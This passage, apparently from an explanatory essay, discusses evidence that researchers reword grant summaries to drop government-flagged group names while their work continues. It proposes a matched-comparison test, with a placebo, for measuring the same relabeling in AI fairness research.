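A recast aim is only a statement about the research, so Xie and colleagues looked for records that the NIH review didn't control, such as clinical trial registrations. They found 45 cases in which a trial's eligibility criteria had named a group that the project's summary later dropped. The criteria dropped the group as well in 7 of these cases (15.6%) and still named it in the other 38. When summaries stayed the same, 4.8% of trials dropped the group. The estimate of this difference is imprecise, and changes in research take longer to appear than changes in a summary, so Xie and colleagues don't claim that the research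 stayed the same.

### Using the pressure as a test

An analyst could run a similar test on AI fairness research by following authors at US universities that depend heavily on federal money, and similar authors elsewhere, from before 2025 to a few years after. She would record whether each paper's title and abstract contain flagged words. A coder who can't see those words would record whether the experiments still compare outcomes for different groups of people.

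Suppose Calder's next abstract replaces "racial bias in lending" with "performance gaps across customer segments", but her results table still has one row for Black applicants and another for white ones. If many exposed authors make this kind of change and the comparison authors don't, that would be good evidence that researchers under pressure reword their papers and carry on with the same work. If the group comparisons disappear along with the old wording, the pressure changed the research.

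The analyst would also need a placebo, such as words that no agency flagged. Xie and colleagues used the names of groups that the government hadn't targeted, including veterans and twins. Based on reviewers' checks, an estimated 47.6% of sentences naming a targeted group were kept with the name removed, compared with 0.2% of sentences naming the other groups, a gap too large for general editing to explain.

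Calder would be dropping words to avoid losing money, whereas an alignment grant gives researchers a reason to add words to win it. People may be more willing to do one than the other, so the result wouldn't measure how often work is relabeled as alignment research. But it would show how easily rewording can cause errors in the classifiers used to count research. If US researchers start to avoid "bias" and "equity", a count based on abstracts could show fairness research shrinking even though the experiments continue.
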